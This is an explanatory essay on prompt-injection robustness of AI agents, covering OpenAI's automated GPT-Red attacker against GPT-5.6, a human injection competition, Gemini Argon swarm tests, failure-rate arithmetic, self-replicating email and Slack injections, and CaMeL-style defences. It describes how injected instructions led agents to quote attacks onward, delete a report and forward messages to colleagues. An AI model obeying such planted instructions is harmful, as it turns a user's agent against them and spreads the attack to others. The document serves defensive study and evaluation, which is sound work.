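OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 separately on several kinds of attack that were not in its training data. Wallace and colleagues ran each of a set of GPT-Red's attacks repeatedly against a defender and measured how often it succeeded. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of these attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search and function calling, and all agentic coding tasks. Attacks still succeeded on every held-out set, at rates from 11 per cent to almost 50 per cent.

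The split by strength is stricter than a random split, which would put many equally strong attacks in both halves. But GPT-Red generated both halves, and a weak attack may use the same strategy as a strong one with less effective wording. So the split tests whether resistance extends to stronger attacks, and is less informative about new strategies. Errors in labels and grading may keep any model from reaching 100 per cent.

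Wallace and colleagues also had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.6 in a replica of a public competition, where it could query the model to refine its injections. GPT-Red's average ASR was below 4 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts it at about 3.8 per cent, and reports that GPT-Red had found attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for people. The GPT-5.6 figure is an average over attempts, so the share of scenarios with at least one success could be higher.

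The replica left out the safeguards a real product would have, which makes GPT-5.6 look easier to attack than it would be in use. But GPT-Red trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained directly against GPT-5.6 might do better, as Yin and colleagues' small attacker did after training against GPT-5.6-Terra, which is less robust than GPT-5.6-Sol.

GPT-5.6 did best on direct injections of types that GPT-Red had already found. It resisted 95.9 per cent of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.1. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections and that OpenAI found no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

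The held-out sets contain attacks that had already succeeded, while the ASR of 0.05 per cent is measured over all attempts, strong and weak. Some of the gap between that figure and the ASR of almost 50 per cent on held-out attacks would therefore appear even if GPT-5.6 had learned nothing specific to its training attacks.

### Human attacks and stronger models

The competition provides evidence about attacks that no automated system wrote. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models available in late 2025. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to cause. An injection succeeded only if it caused that action and kept any sign of it out of the agent's final reply.

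The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, so a model with a low rate per attempt can have many weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks of this kind, because most models ran with their reasoning mode off and real attackers would usually know less about the conversation.

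They then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models, while none of those that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Only 44 attacks in the sample had broken Opus 4.5, and participants may have adapted ideas from one model to another. The result is still further evidence that attacks collected on an easily broken model may pose little threat to a robust one.

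One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This suggests that models from different companies share some weaknesses, perhaps because they learn to follow instructions in similar ways.

Newer models resist most of these human attacks. Kurakin and colleagues cite Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which gives attack success rates below 1 per cent for recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But those tests reuse old attacks, and when a swarm of Argon agents wrote new ones, Argon still resisted in 87 per cent of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66 per cent after 320.

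None of three weaker Gemini models broke Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts. A developer with only those attackers would have measured perfect robustness and found no attacks to train on. When given access to Argon's reasoning, the best of the three broke 8 per cent of scenarios, so hiding the reasoning was part of the protection.

Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless but irrelevant actions as the attacker's goals, such as logging blood pressure while the agent books a tutor. This separates resistance to injection from refusal to cause harm. Argon might refuse to carry out a theft because it is harmful, so the success rates may be higher than they would be for dangerous goals. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the defences Google places outside its models.

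### Small failure rates over many attempts

Over 1,000 independent attempts, a failure rate of 0.05 per cent adds up to

$$1-(1-0.0005)^{1000}\approx 0.39.$$

The attacker would have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one success. With a 3.8 per cent success rate per attempt, 100 attempts would give a 98 per cent chance. An agent that reads thousands of outside messages a day could quickly face 100 attempts if attacks were common.

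However, real attempts are not independent, and the formula overestimates the danger when some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose attacks always succeed in one scenario in 2,000 and never succeed in the rest. The average success rate is 0.05 per cent, but the chance that any of 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario will succeed is still only 0.05 per cent.

The competition's results for Opus 4.5 show this effect. The 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios average about 324 per scenario. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in about 80 per cent of scenarios, but participants succeeded in only 35 per cent. Part of the difference may be due to participants concentrating on some scenarios.

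The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so it underestimates the danger when attackers learn. Argon's swarm broke 13 per cent of scenarios on Argon within 150 attempts. From that figure, the formula predicts about 26 per cent within 320 attempts, but the swarm broke 34 per cent. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation predicts 90 per cent, matching the swarm's result. The gap on Argon is only eight scenarios out of 100, so it may be chance, but it is what one would expect if later attempts benefited from earlier failures.

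An attacker can also reuse an attack that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude or GPT model each had originally broken, at least half worked again. An attacker could therefore make 1,000 attempts on a private copy of an agent, then send the one email that worked to many users. Each of those users would face a risk closer to 50 per cent than to 0.05 per cent, unless the provider noticed and blocked the email.

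### Self-replicating injections

OpenAI has also found a type of prompt injection that models remained vulnerable to after earlier adversarial training. It makes an agent copy the injection into its own emails or files, where other agents may read it, so it can spread like a computer worm. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that the company disclosed the attack on 25 September 2026.

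The Chinese news report *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026) gives more detail on the attacks, which OpenAI found in June while training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red. OpenAI had given the attacker the additional goal of making the model repeat the injection somewhere others could see it. In the simplest example, a user asks an AI agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and arrange a session. Hidden instructions in the email tell the agent to reply in Spanish and quote the entire message. The agent does both, which passes the instructions on to whoever receives the reply.

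In another example, a false system warning in a dataset causes the agent to delete the report it was making and copy the attack into a file. A third attack leads an agent through a series of Slack messages that seem relevant to its task, until it forwards the injection to colleagues. The first two attacks worked on GPT-5.4-mini and the third on GPT-5.5. OpenAI has seen no such attack outside its training environments.

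Both of these models had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. Self-spreading injections were also already known, since Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2024 study of them. But quoting an email looks harmless in a single run, and a grader that checks for stolen data or deleted files would miss it. OpenAI found the weakness after adding self-spreading to the attacker's goals. Rewarding the attacker for new strategies might not have been enough to find it if the list of goals had stayed the same.

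Adversarial training could stop such an attack from spreading without making every agent immune. Suppose each compromised agent sends $n$ copies, a share $a$ of them reach another agent, and each copy that does so takes over that agent with probability $p$. The average number of new agents that each compromised agent takes over is

$$R=n\,a\,p.$$

If an agent sends 20 copies and half reach other agents, the attack keeps growing when $p$ is above 10 per cent and dies out below that. Training that reduced $p$ from 20 to 4 per cent would reduce $R$ from 2 to 0.4. Restricting which agents can send messages would lower $n$. Cross reports that outside commentators recommend such restrictions, while OpenAI plans to include self-replication in the training of future models.

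### Limits outside the model

The case for further protection is that a developer can train and test only on attacks that somebody has thought of or a search has found, and a failed search does not prove that no attack exists. Shi and colleagues consider adversarial training necessary but not sufficient, because nobody can list all possible attacks.

The simplest alternative is to limit permissions. An email assistant that can't send messages can't forward a bank statement, however persuasive a stranger's email is, but it also can't reply on the user's behalf. CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, applies narrower limits by tracking where data comes from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL works and extends it.

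1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads untrusted data.
2. A separate, quarantined model extracts information from emails and other untrusted data. It has no tools and cannot send instructions to the first model.
3. The software that runs the program labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
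4. Before every tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies the call.

For the summary and calendar request, the plan might be to open the inbox, extract the meetings, add them to the calendar and write a summary. The stranger's instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot add a step that forwards the bank statement.

Separating the models is not enough if the attacker can change the data used in a legitimate step. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the statement to an accountant, whose address is somewhere in today's mail. The stranger might supply a false address, and the plan would send the statement there. CaMeL labels the address as coming from the stranger's email, so the policy can stop the call.

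This protection does not depend on whether a model recognises the attack, provided the policy and the software are correct. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, while the agent completes about as many tasks as without it. Ma and colleagues found that some other system-level defences also hold up against adaptive attacks. Of five defences that had stopped nearly all static attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, withstood their adaptive attack.

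### The cost of strict limits

CaMeL completes AgentDojo tasks well but may do worse on more open-ended work, since few of the benchmark's tasks require the agent to change its plan, as a checkout page can. The developer can let the agent revise its plan, but then untrusted text again has some influence over what the agent does.

Ma and colleagues also point out that system-level defences need a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do. If a user only asks the agent to deal with whatever is in an email, a policy strict enough to block the attacker's actions also blocks useful ones. Limits are hardest to set for such requests, which are also the ones on which attacks already succeed most often.

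The guarantee also depends on how developers implement it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it difficult to check in advance how information will flow, even in restricted Python. A policy that tracks sources also does not check whether the content is true. If an injection makes the quarantined model report the wrong time for a meeting, the calendar entry still has the expected source. Training that model to ignore injected instructions could help with errors that the policy cannot detect.

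Developers can combine the two approaches, and some evidence suggests that layers of defence help. On the held-out calendar task, adding the warning about private information to Gemini 2.5 reduced TAP's success rate from 94.6 to 6.2 per cent. With the same warning, TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 was 10.8 per cent, so the warning accounts for most of the protection and the trained model for a smaller part. However, the warning is only text in the prompt, and it may stop a user from sharing private data on purpose. Shi and colleagues also suspect that it would work less well against attacks that need several tool calls. They suggest combining adversarial training with CaMeL, but their experiment does not test this.

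In such a combination, a developer could use strict policies for rare actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as a payment to a new account, because asking the user to confirm takes little time. The agent would still depend mostly on its training when reading web pages and drafting replies, where a rule can seldom separate a helpful instruction from a harmful one.
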